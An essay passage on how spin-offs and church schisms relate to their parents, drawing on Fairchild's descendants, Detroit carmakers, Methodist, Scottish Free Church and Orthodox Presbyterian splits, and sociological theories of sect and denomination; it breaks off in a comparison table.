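Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, studied 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. In 137 of them, at least one founder had recently worked at another firm in the area. Such founders bring clients, contacts, and routines for dividing work, paying people and resolving disputes. Phillips found that these transfers lowered the new firm's risk of failure and raised the old firm's. The new firm did worse if its parent was failing, which suggests that founders pass on bad habits as well as good ones. Phillips argued that such new firms tend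 to replicate their parents, but he measured survival, so the likeness remains an assumption.

Boeker's *Strategic Change* (1989) found that the circumstances of a firm's founding fix its first strategy by building agreement around it, and that later conditions affect whether the strategy survives. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Organizational growth*, a study of chip firms founded between 1978 and 1985 found that the founding team had more effect on a firm's growth than later chief executives did, and that the team's effect grew over the years.

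People often take findings like these as a reason to expect a spin-off to stay like its parent, which seems right for the skills its founders bring with them. But a founding strategy is often one the parent rejected, and if founding strategies last, the disagreement should last too. Intel's founders brought Fairchild's knowledge of MOS with them and designed the company around a complaint about Fairchild.

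The evidence on how spin-offs affect the parent company is mixed. Phillips found that employees who leave to found a new firm endanger the old one. McKendrick, Wade and Jaffee (2009), in *A Good Riddance?*, found that disk-drive companies with technologically successful spin-offs fell behind at first but eventually outperformed companies that had lost nobody. They argued that a departure can force an old firm to adapt. Fairchild did adapt after 1961, when it took up the integrated circuit. But between 1967 and 1969 it lost its general manager and its heads of production, research and marketing, and it never fully recovered.

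### Shared technology, separate products

Fairchild's descendants came to resemble Fairchild and one another in their basic technology, but so did nearly every other chip company. Even Texas Instruments and Motorola, which had no ancestry at Fairchild, adopted the planar process. In Fairchild's laboratory reports for 1960 to 1966, Holbrook and colleagues found 71 outside firms that either gave Fairchild information or received it. Intel's early work on MOS opened a market in computer memories that many other firms then entered. When a method spreads this widely, finding it in both a parent and its spin-off is weak evidence that the spin-off inherited it.

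Linear Technology and Cypress each entered a market its parent did not want, so they had less reason to fight their parents over customers. Linear Technology split from National in 1981 because its founder, who ran National's analog division, thought National treated analog chips (which amplify signals and do other non-digital work) as a stepping stone to a better business. Cypress split from AMD in 1982 to make CMOS chips, a type that used little power but was then extremely slow and did not interest AMD.

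Zilog was the exception among the leading spin-offs because it sold much the same thing to the same buyers as its parent, Intel. Federico Faggin, who had invented Intel's first microprocessor, founded Zilog after leaving Intel in the mid-1970s. He saw how to improve a later Intel microprocessor, the 8080. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Ganco, 2013) reports that the resulting Z80 was faster and cheaper.

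Ganco's main study helps to explain why some knowledge spread across the industry and some went only into new firms. It covers inventors at large American chip companies from 1973 to 2003 and scores their patents for complexity, meaning how far a change in one component affects how the others perform. Inventors with more complex patents were less likely to join a rival and more likely to start a company. Ganco argues that an established firm can adopt a simple improvement on its own, whereas a complex one may require it to change many things at once, and a new firm has no existing arrangements to change. On this view, a company can reasonably turn down a good idea, although founders may still remember the refusal as a quarrel.

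Intel kept Fairchild's informal style of management. But its founders had watched colleagues leave Fairchild one after another, and they decided to discourage departures from Intel by threatening to sue over trade secrets, whether or not any were at stake, according to a history of the company that Klepper cites. Fairchild had likewise sued the people who left for Rheem in 1959. Neither company stopped the departures. Intel produced six spin-offs in its first 19 years, and all six grew large enough to appear on the consultants' list. National, where Sporck had gone for better treatment, produced nine in 20 years.

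The reasons founders gave for leaving bear on whether a company can be said to have kept to its principles. Klepper lists 13 leading Silicon Valley spin-offs, including Fairchild itself, and cites disagreement over strategy as a cause in five and conflict with management in nine. Often the managers had arrived with an owner from another industry. For example, after Philco bought the chip maker General Microelectronics, cancelled its stock options and moved it to Philadelphia, some of its engineers left to found Electronic Arrays. One of Fairchild's original eight, who had already helped start two other companies, founded Intersil in 1967 because Union Carbide would not give him stock options.

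A founder who left over pay or an absentee owner can easily stay true to that complaint by owning shares and answering to better-informed investors. National later stopped being unusual because stock options became common across Silicon Valley. But such a complaint is weak evidence of how the new firm will behave once its own founders are in charge.

### The same pattern in Detroit

Chips might be a special case because the technology changed unusually fast and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Klepper therefore made the same calculations for the American car industry, where 142 spin-offs entered between 1899 and 1924. Firms that were leading producers at some point generated 0.094 spin-offs a year, compared with 0.025 for the others. About 20% of the leading firms' spin-offs became leaders themselves, compared with 5% of the rest. With the larger sample, this last difference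 was statistically significant, which makes the weaker result for chips easier to believe.

Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, attributes the rise of both Detroit and Silicon Valley mainly to this passing of ability from parent to spin-off, and less to advantages of location. But Michigan stopped enforcing non-compete agreements after 1905, and California did not enforce them either, so the comparison does not show what would have happened under stricter law.

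Olds Motor Works had a role in Detroit's car industry similar to Fairchild's in semiconductors. It was an early success whose controlling owner knew little about manufacturing, and it produced seven spin-offs in its short time as an independent company. The new Detroit firms' first cars shared features with their parent companies' cars but appealed to different buyers. Henry Ford founded Cadillac in 1902, and its stockholders pushed him out because he was slow to finish cars. His next company sold cheap cars to the masses, while Cadillac moved into luxury cars.

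But at least one Detroit spin-off later refused to build the kind of car its founders had left their old employer to make. Roy Chapin and Howard Coffin, who had left Olds because it would not build their small four-cylinder car, founded E.R. Thomas-Detroit in 1906 with money from E.R. Thomas, who made expensive cars. To dilute Thomas's control, they persuaded Hugh Chalmers, a well-known marketing executive from the cash register company NCR, to buy half of Thomas's shares. Three years after they had left Olds, Coffin designed another small car to compete with Ford's Model T, and Chalmers declined to build it. Chapin and Coffin helped start another firm, Hudson, to make it. In 1913 the assistant general manager of Chalmers's company also left to make small cars.

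Klepper does not explain Chalmers's reasons in detail, but the company's position on small cars changed soon after it got a new head who had not been part of the original quarrel. This suggests that the change of leadership mattered. At General Motors, new leadership had the opposite effect. Its bankers ousted the founder, William Durant, and abandoned the small, cheap cars he had been developing, so he continued them at a new company, Chevrolet. He then used Chevrolet to win back control of General Motors, which absorbed it. General Motors later used Chevrolet to overtake Ford, which had to scrap the Model T.

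## The Methodists, who came to resemble the church they left and then split again

The Methodists took more than fifty years to leave the Church of England, whereas the founders of chip and car companies usually resigned on a particular day. The Methodists' founder, John Wesley, never left. He was an Anglican priest who wanted a more serious religious life than most parishes offered. From 1739 he preached in fields to people who seldom went to church, and he organized those who responded into societies. Each society had classes of about a dozen people, who met every week and told a leader how they were living. Members carried tickets that had to be renewed every quarter, and Wesley's preachers could refuse. Wesley still expected members to take communion at the parish church.

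The two bodies finally separated over who had the authority to ordain preachers and give communion. After American independence many Anglican clergy went home, and American Methodists had almost nobody to baptise their children or give them communion. In 1784 Wesley ordained preachers for them, although Anglican rules allowed only bishops to ordain and he was not one. That December the Americans set up the Methodist Episcopal Church, with about 15,000 members. Wesley died in 1791, still an Anglican priest, with about 72,000 followers in Britain. In 1795 the British Methodists let their own preachers give communion where the local society wanted it, which made them a separate church in practice.

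### Growth in America

Methodists grew from 2.5% of American religious adherents in 1776 to 34.2% in 1850, according to course notes from Virginia Commonwealth University. The share of Americans who belonged to a church doubled over the same period, from 17% to 34%, so Methodists went from about four in every 1,000 Americans to about 117. The Episcopalians, the American branch of Wesley's own church, fell from 15.7% of adherents to 3.5%, about a tenth of the Methodist share.

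The Methodist church cost little to run. TruthUnity's *The Spiritual Drive*, which summarises the work of sociologists Roger Finke and Rodney Stark, describes local leaders who received little or no pay, and circuit riders who spent most of their days on horseback for very low wages. A church that spends so little on preachers can afford to send them to places that could never support a resident minister.

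Methodists fell from 117 per 1,000 Americans to 36 by 1990, according to Sweeten's *Growing Churches* (2005), which quotes Finke. Finke blames twentieth-century clergy who played down sin and salvation in favour of relevance. Immigration also contributed, since the arrival of millions of Catholics would have reduced the Methodist share whatever ministers preached. But the Southern Baptists faced the same immigration. Between 1900 and 1998 Methodist membership fell from 5.5% of the population to 3.1%, while Southern Baptist membership more than doubled, according to PBS's *Protestants*.

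### Niebuhr's theory

H. Richard Niebuhr placed church and sect at opposite ends of a spectrum and tried to explain why groups move along it. His 1929 book on the social sources of denominations argued that a sect rarely keeps its original form for longer than a generation. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Church and Sect* lists the mechanisms behind this change.

The first is children. The founding members joined as adults after a conversion, often giving something up to do so, but their children grow up inside the group. The group sets up classes to teach them, and after a while knowing the doctrine counts for as much as conversion.

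The members also get richer, because sober and thrifty people tend to prosper, and this gives them more to lose from quarrelling with the society around them. In 1786 Wesley warned that religion makes people hard-working and frugal, that these habits make them rich, and that riches then weaken their religion. The only remedy he could offer was to give the money away.

Finally, the group begins to train and pay its clergy. Trained ministers learn professional standards that other churches share, and their salaries depend on the members who can afford to give.

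Niebuhr thought the change both inevitable and shameful. *The Sect to Denomination Process in America* (1965) explains that as a sect becomes respectable, it leaves behind poor people whose needs it no longer meets, and they form the next sect. First Things' *Social Sources of Denominationalism* quotes Niebuhr's complaint that churches made "their own self-preservation and extension the primary object of their endeavour".

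All three mechanisms would operate without competitors, since a sect with no rivals would still have children, savings and ministers. This makes Niebuhr's theory more useful for thinking about AI laboratories than a general appeal to market pressure, because it identifies where in the organisation to look. A company has no members by birth, but it does have staff who joined after the founding and took no part in the quarrel.

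*The Sect to Denomination Process in America* applies the theory to the Freewill Baptists, a New England group of the late eighteenth century that at first took the Bible as its only statement of belief. But in 1834 the group published a formal treatise on its doctrines, citing "the exigency of the times". In 1846 one of its preachers recalled riding hundreds of miles in earlier years without earning enough to shoe his horse. By 1854 an observer thought the average salary was about $200 a year, and a few years later ministers in Michigan were meeting to study scripture in the original languages. The change was uneven, as a traveller in Indiana reported at about the same time that the Freewill Baptist ministers there were nearly illiterate and that their churches survived mainly in the backwoods.

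Stark and the sociologist William Bainbridge argued that the children of a sect's members would rise in social status even if the sect did nothing to help them. Sects recruit heavily among the poor, and the children of people far below the average tend to land closer to it. Everton (2005), in *Social Mobility and Sect Transformation*, tested this on 3,229 white American men surveyed between 1991 and 2000, all still in the religious tradition they grew up in. He sorted jobs into five levels and compared each man with his father. Among the conservative Protestants, 21% of fathers had held top-level jobs, against 37% in the mainline churches, the older and more liberal Protestant bodies such as the United Methodists.

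In Everton's preferred model, conservative Protestants were about twice as likely as other men to rise one level and almost eight times as likely to rise four. But in the raw data, 27% of conservative Protestant farmers' sons reached the top level, compared with 23% of mainline farmers' sons, so most of the eightfold difference comes from the model's adjustments. Everton also did not test whether richer members then change their churches, the step that matters most to Niebuhr.

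A more basic objection, from the sociologist David Martin, is that the Methodists were never a sect, as First Things' *Denominations and Sects* reports. A sect claims to be the only way to salvation, whereas the Methodists claimed only to be one way among many. If Martin is right, Niebuhr's best-known example began partway between sect and church. The case is still worth keeping, though, because the Methodists of 1784 plainly asked more of their members than those of 1900 did.

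The strongest sign that the Methodists came to resemble the Church of England is that the two nearly reunited. British Methodists accepted a plan of union, and Anglican assemblies voted on it in 1969 and 1972. Both times a majority approved it, but not the 75% the plan required. Many opponents doubted whether Methodist ministers had been validly ordained. The two churches had grown close on nearly everything except the ordinations that had divided them, which Wesley began almost two centuries earlier.

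### The Free Methodists and the Nazarenes

In America, Methodists who wanted the old strictness back had already begun to leave. In 1857 Benjamin Titus Roberts, a minister in western New York, attacked what he called "New School Methodism" in print. He objected that the church rented out its pews, tolerated slaveholders and members of secret societies such as the Freemasons, and had stopped insisting on holiness. His regional conference expelled him in 1858. Two years later he and his allies founded the Free Methodist Church, where all the seats were free.

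The Civil War ended slavery, and the larger Methodist church later stopped renting pews, so it moved to the Free Methodists' position on both disputed points. The Free Methodists still did not rejoin it, and they kept other distinctive rules, including a ban on musical instruments in worship, which they relaxed only in 1943.

The next departures came out of the holiness movement, whose followers believed, as Wesley had, that a Christian could be freed from deliberate sin in this life. Phineas Bresee, a prominent Methodist minister in Los Angeles, wanted to work at a mission to the city's poor. The Methodist authorities would not appoint him to it, so he left their ministry in 1894 and founded the Church of the Nazarene the next year. Mergers with similar groups from the East and the South in 1907 and 1908 brought it to about 10,000 members. Juicy Ecumenism's *How Big is the United Methodist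 Split So Far?* (2023), which compares American denominations, lists 4,474 organised Nazarene congregations and another 745 in formation.

Bresee's church fits Niebuhr's theory. It began among poor people whom the Methodists were neglecting, and the Nazarenes soon had colleges of their own and opened a seminary in 1945. But a refused appointment and an expulsion also contributed to these two splits, and Niebuhr's theory does little to explain such events.

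### What 68 schisms have in common

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, looked for the conditions that make a split more likely. They reconstructed the histories of 178 Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denominations, leaving out any that never reached 1,000 members. They found 68 schisms in 9,358 observations, each covering one denomination for one year. The average rate was about 0.8 schisms a year for every 100 denominations, or one schism about every 130 years for a typical denomination.

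The rate depended on what had happened to the denomination recently. In their final model the yearly chance of a schism, *r*, is

after a founding or merger: *r* = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 × ln *t*)

after a schism: *r* = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 × ln *t*)

where *t* is the number of years since the event and ln is the natural logarithm. One year after a founding or merger *r* is 0.21%, and one year after a schism it is 0.04%, a fivefold difference. After ten years the figures are 0.07% and 0.05%, and after about twenty they meet. Sutton and Chaves suggest that the adults who live through a merger resent it, and that a generation raised under the new arrangements does not. A schism, for its part, separates the people who were quarrelling and leaves both sides more united for a while.

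These percentages are for a denomination of 1,000 members. Larger denominations split more often, and by the model's estimates one with a million members has about twenty times the risk of one with 1,000. Belonging to the main liberal federation of churches, now the National Council of Churches, cut the rate of splitting by about 70%. Belonging to the conservative federations had no effect, so Sutton and Chaves attributed the lower rate to the liberal churches' tolerance of disagreement.

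The study also tested several measures of outside conditions. It used the Protestant share of the population, the number of religious periodicals and the rate of business failures to represent resources, and wars and immigration to represent social conflict. None had a detectable effect. But the study could easily have missed a modest effect, because it covered only 68 schisms and the measures were the same for every denomination in a given year.

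Sutton and Chaves conclude that denominations split mainly because people resist attempts at central control, and that doctrine alone does not explain the splits. Methodist history fits this conclusion. Northern and southern Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784 and had lived with a compromise since 1816. They split after 1844, when the national conference tried to remove a southern bishop who had acquired slaves by inheritance and marriage. An earlier group had left in 1828 over the centralisation of the church. The Presbyterian split of 1936 similarly grew out of a fight over rival mission boards.

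The statistics support the conclusion less firmly than the stories do. The researchers found no effect when they measured centralisation directly, by counting a denomination's national offices and checking whether it had a single headquarters. Whether bishops governed the congregations made no difference either. The researchers' case rests on treating foundings and mergers as acts of centralisation, but a church may also split soon after its founding because its members are finding out how much they disagree.

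The northern and southern churches and the group that had left in 1828 merged in 1939, more than 70 years after the Civil War settled the question of slavery. The merger caused another small schism, because some southern congregations refused to belong to a denomination that included Black congregations.

### Whether a church can become strict again

Niebuhr assumed that churches moved only away from conflict with the society around them. Finke and Stark (2001) argued in *The new holy clubs* that a church that depends on its members' support can also move back toward conflict. The title refers to the strict student group that Wesley led at Oxford. Finke and Stark reasoned that high demands drive away free riders, people who enjoy a church's services but contribute little. The members who stay give more time and money, so a strict congregation can offer more than a relaxed one.

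They tested this on United Methodist congregations. The United Methodist Church was formed in 1968, when the merged church of 1939 joined a smaller body, and it lost members almost from the start. Christianity Today's *Turning the Mainline Around*, a 2003 article by a historian and a sociologist who had worked with Finke, reports the main result from a related book by the pair. Congregations with evangelical pastors, meaning those committed to conversion and the authority of the Bible, had fast-rising attendance and spending. Some still shrank, but at half the rate of congregations without such pastors. The regional conferences with the most evangelical pastors, in the South and Southeast, had begun to grow.

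This shows that stricter congregations did better, which doesn't necessarily mean the church became stricter. Bishops appoint Methodist pastors, and a sensible bishop would send an evangelical to a congregation that already wanted one. The South's population was also growing. The church's leadership did become somewhat stricter, however. In 1972 its governing General Conference declared "theological pluralism" an essential feature of Methodism, but in 1988 it dropped the term and affirmed the primacy of Scripture.

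Christianity Today therefore expected the evangelicals to win from inside the church. They had organised groups with hundreds of thousands of members, they promised to stay, and their supporters among the clergy were younger than average. The article suggested that they might outlive the liberals if all else failed, but they began to leave sixteen years later.

### The departures of 2019 to 2023

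The quarrel was over homosexuality. The church's rules forbade same-sex weddings and the ordination of openly gay clergy, and conservatives won a vote to tighten those rules at a special General Conference in 2019. But many American bishops and regional conferences declined to enforce them, and conservatives concluded that their victory meant nothing.

The same conference adopted a temporary rule, in force until the end of 2023, that let a congregation keep its property if it voted to leave and met its financial obligations. Normally it would have lost its building, because Methodist congregations hold their buildings in trust for the denomination. Christianity Today reported that 7,659 congregations got permission to leave, 5,642 of them in the rule's last year, and called it the largest denominational divide in the United States since the Civil War. These congregations were a quarter of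 the church's American total.

| United Methodist Church in the United States | Figure |
|---|---|
| Congregations before the departures | about 30,000 |
| Congregations at the end of 2023 | 22,096 |
| Members at the end of 2022 | about 5.7 million |
| Members in 2024 | 3.99 million |
| Members in 2025 | 3.81 million |

The 2023 congregation count comes from UM News' *Tracking the official disaffiliation data*, and the latest membership figures come from Christianity Daily's *United Methodist Church Sees US Membership Decline by 174,000 in 2025* (2026). Departures have continued since the deadline. A large Dallas congregation now claims to have left, according to Wingfield's *Today's UMC has only 3 megachurches* (2026).

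For a church with six million members in the liberal federation, 51 years after a merger, Sutton and Chaves's formula gives a chance of schism of about 0.5% a year, which is below the average. One unlikely event does not refute a statistical model, and their wider argument fits this case better, since the church had argued about homosexuality for almost fifty years before its conference tried to enforce a single rule. But the people who left this time had wanted more enforcement from the centre, whereas the southerners left in 1844 to escape it.

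Niebuhr's account of who leaves fits poorly, because nothing suggests that the leavers were the poor whom a comfortable church had forgotten. The departing congregations were about the same size as those that stayed, and some were very large. UM News' *Study shows shift in disaffiliations* reports that mostly African American congregations were 7.2% of the total in 2019 but only 1.4% of those leaving. The departures were concentrated in the South and Midwest.

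Conservatives launched the Global Methodist Church in 2022. By mid-2023, about half of the congregations leaving the United Methodist Church had joined it, according to The Week's *The United Methodist Church has lost 20% of U.S. congregations in schism*. By September 2024 it had 4,733 congregations, about 80% of them American, according to RealClearReligion's *A New Methodist Denomination Emerges* (2024).

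The conservative congregations that left the United Methodist Church took with them the votes that had kept its bans on gay clergy and same-sex weddings in place, and in 2024 its General Conference removed the bans by large majorities. The two churches are now further apart on these issues than they were at the split, although the breakaway church has not changed its position.

In other respects the new church looks much like the old one. It has a General Conference and bishops, and in September 2026 it adopted Articles of Faith and elected eight bishops to six-year terms, according to Christianity Daily's *Global Methodist Church Adopts Articles of Faith, Elects Eight Bishops* (2026). The main change in government is that it does not hold its congregations' buildings in trust, so they can leave more easily than they could have left the United Methodists. It is about as old as Anthropic,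 and too young to show whether it will stay strict. The Global Methodist Church started with a trained clergy, comfortable members and a majority who had grown up Methodist, which Wesley's movement took several generations to acquire.

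## Two Presbyterian splits, Scotland in 1843 and the United States in 1936

The British Methodists came close to rejoining the Church of England, but the plan fell short in a vote. After 86 years, most of the Free Church of Scotland returned to the church it had left. The Orthodox Presbyterian Church, which conservatives founded in the United States in 1936, remains separate. Both breakaways were Presbyterian: ministers and elected elders govern the church through a hierarchy of courts, from the congregation up to a national General Assembly. Both also took their doctrine from the Westminster Confession, a strict Calvinist statement of 1646. Their original form of government and doctrine therefore explain little of why their histories differed.

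### The walkout of 1843

In the Church of Scotland, the state church, a patron chose the minister for a vacant parish. The patron was usually a local landowner, and otherwise the Crown or a town council. In 1834 the General Assembly gave congregations a veto, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the patrons' right to impose their choice. The church's Evangelical party, led by the preacher Thomas Chalmers, now objected both that patrons could force a minister on an unwilling parish and that the state's courts could tell the church whom to accept.

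On 18 May 1843 Chalmers and his supporters walked out of the General Assembly in Edinburgh, went to another hall and signed away their salaries, churches and houses. According to *Leaving the Church* (Paul and Sawkins, 2024), 454 of the 1,195 ministers, or 38%, joined the new Free Church. Perhaps half of the lay members left too, according to *After the Disruption* (Brown, 2019).

Paul and Sawkins also estimated how much a minister's circumstances affected his decision to leave. Younger ministers were more likely to leave, as were those in crowded parishes and those serving the 200 or so chapels recently built in growing towns under Chalmers's leadership. Salary and marriage made no clear difference. Leaving was less risky in a town, where a congregation could rent a hall and charge for seats, than in the country, where a hostile landowner could refuse to sell a site. The model did not measure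 belief, which probably mattered most in the Highlands. Half of the 20 districts with the highest share of departures were there, although many of the parishes were poor and thinly populated.

Some landlords dismissed tenants and labourers who joined the Free Church. It still had more than 750 churches and 500 schools within five years.

### What happened when the parent gave way

The Free Church's founders still believed that the state should support a national church, a belief they called the Establishment Principle. They objected only to the terms, and said they would return if those were put right. Cranmer, in *Christian Doctrine and Judicial Review*, quotes Chalmers telling the first Free Church assembly that "we quit a vitiated Establishment, but would rejoice in returning to a pure one".

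The Church of Scotland at first repealed its own reforms, but a younger group of ministers, tired of the quarrel, gradually took over. They raised about £400,000 from private donors to endow some 150 new parishes, reviving a plan Chalmers had made before the split. They also brought in organs and hymns, and some argued that the Westminster Confession was a product of its time. By 1870 about 44% of Scots belonged to the Church of Scotland and about 25% to the Free Church, according to the estimates Brown cites.

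The Church of Scotland began asking Parliament to end patronage in 1869, and in 1874 Parliament did so, letting congregations, including their women members, elect their ministers. Many in the church hoped that the people who had left would return, but the Free Church resented the change. Its members had sacrificed a great deal to oppose patronage, and the Church of Scotland was now getting rid of it without sacrificing anything. That same year the Free Church joined another denomination, the United Presbyterians, in a campaign to strip the Church of Scotland of its state status and endowments. In 1875 the Free Church's General Assembly declared that the existing connection between church and state should end, which is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's speech.

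The parent church abolished patronage a generation after the walkout of 1843. Doing so earlier might have prevented the split, but it was not enough to reverse it. Nobody had settled whether the state's courts could overrule the church, and the Free Church had spent 30 years building its own colleges and congregations and competed with the parent for members.

### The minority that won the property

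The Free Church instead moved toward the United Presbyterians, who were more liberal in doctrine and opposed state churches altogether. To reassure them, it passed an act in 1892 stating that it did not teach that God condemns people regardless of their own sin, although the Confession's wording is much harsher. Three conservatives left the next year to found the Free Presbyterian Church. In 1900 the majority of the Free Church merged with the United Presbyterians to form the United Free Church. A minority refused and tried to continue the old Free Church's assembly, but found the gates of its hall locked and guarded by two policemen.

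The minority sued for the property, lost twice in the Scottish courts and appealed to the House of Lords. Six judges heard the appeal, but one of them, Lord Shand, died before they gave judgment. Seven judges then reheard the case, and in August 1904 they found for the minority by five to two. Cranmer mentions a rumour that Shand had favoured the majority church, which would have split the first panel three to three, but treats it as speculation.

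Lord Halsbury, the senior judge, said that a court should not decide whether a doctrine is sound, only what the donors gave their money for. The Free Church had sent Chalmers's speech to possible supporters when raising money, so Halsbury concluded that it held its property in trust for a church that believed in the Establishment Principle and the whole Confession. People could change their beliefs, but "their successors have no right to change the object endowed". He added that the two churches still disagreed and had adopted wording loose enough for each to keep its old views.

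The majority church had followed the proper procedure, which required the consent of most of its regional courts. Lord Davey answered that this procedure governed how the Assembly used its existing powers and did not give it new ones.

Lord Macnaghten, dissenting, thought that a church free of the state must at least be able to revise its own creed. He mocked the treatment of Chalmers's speech as a prospectus, as if the church were a company selling shares. Lord Lindley, the other dissenter, pointed out that the Free Church's model property deed, drafted in 1844, had allowed for union with other churches. This seems the better argument, because if the case depends on what the donors agreed to, as Halsbury argued, the deed is better evidence than a speech. Lord Alverstone, in the majority, replied that a power to unite did not include a power to hand the money to a church that rejected the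 founding principles.

The ruling gave 24 ministers and their followers property worth an estimated £10 million, according to *Church Union*, a 1904 cable in the Hawera & Normanby Star. They had only about 30 congregations. Parliament responded with the Churches (Scotland) Act 1905, which set up a commission to divide the property fairly between the two sides.

The Spectator's *The Decision Against the United Free Church of Scotland* (1904) warned that the principle applied to every church outside the establishment. A church that changed its creed could lose its property to a minority that refused the change, unless its deeds clearly reserved the power to make it. The Church of Scotland was worried too, since its ministers had come to treat their assent to the Confession as a general one, and Halsbury, in a judgment that favoured strict doctrine, had read the text literally. Parliament therefore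 added a clause to the 1905 act that allowed the Church of Scotland looser doctrine by letting it choose its own wording for that assent.

### The reunion of 1929

In 1921 Parliament recognised the Church of Scotland's independence in spiritual matters, settling the rest of the 1843 dispute. The United Free Church joined the Church of Scotland in October 1929. The Evening Post's *Scottish Church Union* (1929) quotes Lord Sands, a judge who had helped bring the churches together, saying that the great chasm of 86 years was closing. The reunited church had about four-fifths of Scotland's churchgoers, according to BiblicalTraining's *United Free Church of Scotland*.

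This time the churches arranged a settlement with the dissenters in advance. Thirty-three congregations stayed out and received £25,000 for their claims to the property. The Free Presbyterian Church of Scotland reported in its magazine that many other congregations were almost equally divided. The group that stayed out later grew to more than 90 congregations with about 17,000 members, but it now has 47 congregations and 1,782 communicants, according to *United Free Church of Scotland*.

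The minorities that kept the older doctrine went on splitting. In 1988 the Free Presbyterians suspended Lord Mackay, then Britain's Lord Chancellor, for attending Catholic funeral masses for two colleagues, and afterwards they lost about a quarter of their members. The Free Church that had won in 1904 split in 2000, when 22 ministers left to form the Free Church of Scotland (Continuing) after a long fight over a professor whom conservatives thought too liberal. The two sides were soon arguing about buildings.

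### Machen and the Orthodox Presbyterians

The American dispute was about what ministers had to believe. By the 1920s many ministers in the Presbyterian Church in the U.S.A., the main northern body, treated doctrines such as the virgin birth as open to interpretation. J. Gresham Machen, a New Testament scholar at Princeton Theological Seminary, argued in a 1923 book that liberal Protestantism was a different religion from Christianity. The next year more than 1,200 ministers signed a protest against the General Assembly's attempt to require ministers to accept five such doctrines.

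In 1929 the General Assembly reorganised Princeton's government and gave two of the signers seats on its new board. Machen and several colleagues left and founded Westminster Theological Seminary in Philadelphia, but they remained ministers of the same church. Machen believed the church's foreign missions board was sending out liberals, and in 1933 he helped set up a rival board. The General Assembly ordered ministers to leave the rival board. Machen refused, and a church court suspended him from the ministry. In June 1936, after his appeal had failed, he and his supporters founded their own church. The parent church sued over the new church's name, and in 1939 the new church became the Orthodox Presbyterian Church.

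The 1936 split fits Sutton and Chaves's finding that churches tend to split when the centre tries to enforce its authority. The conservatives had put up with liberal colleagues for years, and most conservatives never left. The new church had a few thousand members in its early years, while the parent church had about two million. Congregations that left usually lost their buildings.

Machen died on 1 January 1937, and the church split within months. A group led by Carl McIntire left to form the Bible Presbyterian Church. The group wanted members to abstain from alcohol and wanted more room for the belief that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign on earth. With the people who wanted stricter rules of behaviour gone, those who remained were united mainly by the Confession.

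The Orthodox Presbyterian Church now has slightly more than 30,000 members, about 3% as many as its parent's successor, the Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.). The parent church has moved further from Machen's position since 1936. In 1967 it stopped treating the Westminster Confession as its only doctrinal standard and adopted a collection of creeds, and in 2011 its successor began allowing openly gay candidates to become ministers. Scottish patronage was a law that Parliament could repeal without changing anyone's faith. The American parent could not have satisfied Machen so easily, because many of its ministers sincerely disagreed with him.

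### Why strict churches keep their members committed

The parent church's course explains why the Orthodox Presbyterians had no reason to return, but not why they stayed strict when Niebuhr expected a sect to relax within a generation. One explanation is the free-rider argument that Finke and Stark applied to the Methodists. The economist Laurence Iannaccone had already used it in *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992) to show that even odd and burdensome rules can benefit perfectly rational members.

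Suppose ten people attend a congregation. Six of them, out of conviction, each give up time and money worth 4, and the other four give nothing. The singing, teaching and company are better when a larger share of those present take part, so let attendance be worth 10 times the share who give. With six givers out of ten, attendance is worth 6 to each person.

The church then forbids work, shopping and sport on Sundays. The rule makes each giver worse off by only 1, because the givers seldom did those things anyway. It makes each of the others worse off by 9, which is more than they gain from attending, so they leave.

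| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| People attending | 10 | 6 |
| People who give | 6 | 6 |
| Value of attending | 6 | 10 |
| Left for each giver | 6 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Left for each free rider | 6 | they have left |

The givers are better off, even though the rule burdens them too. The burden has to be much smaller for them than for the free riders. If it were more than 4 for each giver, they would be worse off than when they were supporting the free riders.

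Survey data from 1987 to 1989 support the theory. McBride (2014), in *Why Churches Need Free-riders*, calculated that members of strict American denominations gave 3.4% of their income to their churches, compared with 2.2% for members of other denominations. This does not prove that strictness causes generosity, since generous people may prefer strict churches. Jehovah's Witnesses, though strict, gave only 2.0%, less than members of the mainstream Presbyterian churches, but money is a poor measure of commitment in a group that expects its members to preach from door to door.

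McBride's main objection is that strict churches have many free riders and often seek them out. About as many people attend Jehovah's Witnesses' meetings without preaching as go out to preach, and Mormon leaders send visitors to members who contribute little. McBride argues that people learn to value a church by taking part in it, so a free rider may later become a contributor, and a church that turned all free riders away would eventually run out of members. Only groups such as the Amish, which grow by having children, can be that strict.

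The theory only partly fits the Orthodox Presbyterians. They require their ministers and elders to accept the Westminster Confession and expect members to keep Sunday for worship, but they have no distinctive dress or diet, and they refused to ban alcohol. Leaving the parent church in 1936 was a hardship, which probably discouraged the half-committed from joining. But joining the Free Church in 1843 was hard too, especially for tenants of hostile landlords, and the Free Church still became less strict. Hardship at a church's founding does not discourage half-committed people from joining 40 years later.

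### Small sects and sects that turn back

Niebuhr drew his theory largely from groups that had grown, such as the Methodists. Stark and Bainbridge later collected figures on 417 sects founded in the United States and found that most had stayed small. Nearly a third had never had more members than when they began, and only about 6% were growing fast. A sect that attracts few newcomers has fewer people who want to relax its rules, so drift toward the parent may happen mostly in sects that grow. The Orthodox Presbyterians did better than most of these sects but are still a very small church.

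A sect can also become stricter again, as Finke and Stark argued, though they could not name a whole denomination that had done so. Lawson (2001), in *Sectarian Groups and Social Issues*, thinks they overlooked the Mormons, whom the sociologist Armand Mauss had studied. The Mormons gave up polygamy and their separate government in the 1890s, under pressure from the federal government, and spent the next half-century becoming more like other Americans. Mauss argued that they partly reversed course from about 1950 because they feared losing their distinct identity. Their leaders put new emphasis on traditional family roles and opposed the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposal to add equality of the sexes to the US constitution.

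Other scholars of Mormonism think the assimilation continued. Lawson considers the Southern Baptists and the Missouri Synod Lutherans stronger examples of a reversal. He also observes that sects tend to keep conservative positions for a decade or two after society and the mainstream churches have changed theirs, so some apparent returns to strictness may be churches that have not changed. For example, a belief in traditional family roles was unremarkable in 1950 but set a church apart by 1980.

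### The five questions for both churches

| | Free Church and its successor, 1843 to 1929 | Orthodox Presbyterian Church, since 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed point | Kept, until the parent conceded it in 1874 and 1921 | Kept, while the parent moved further away |
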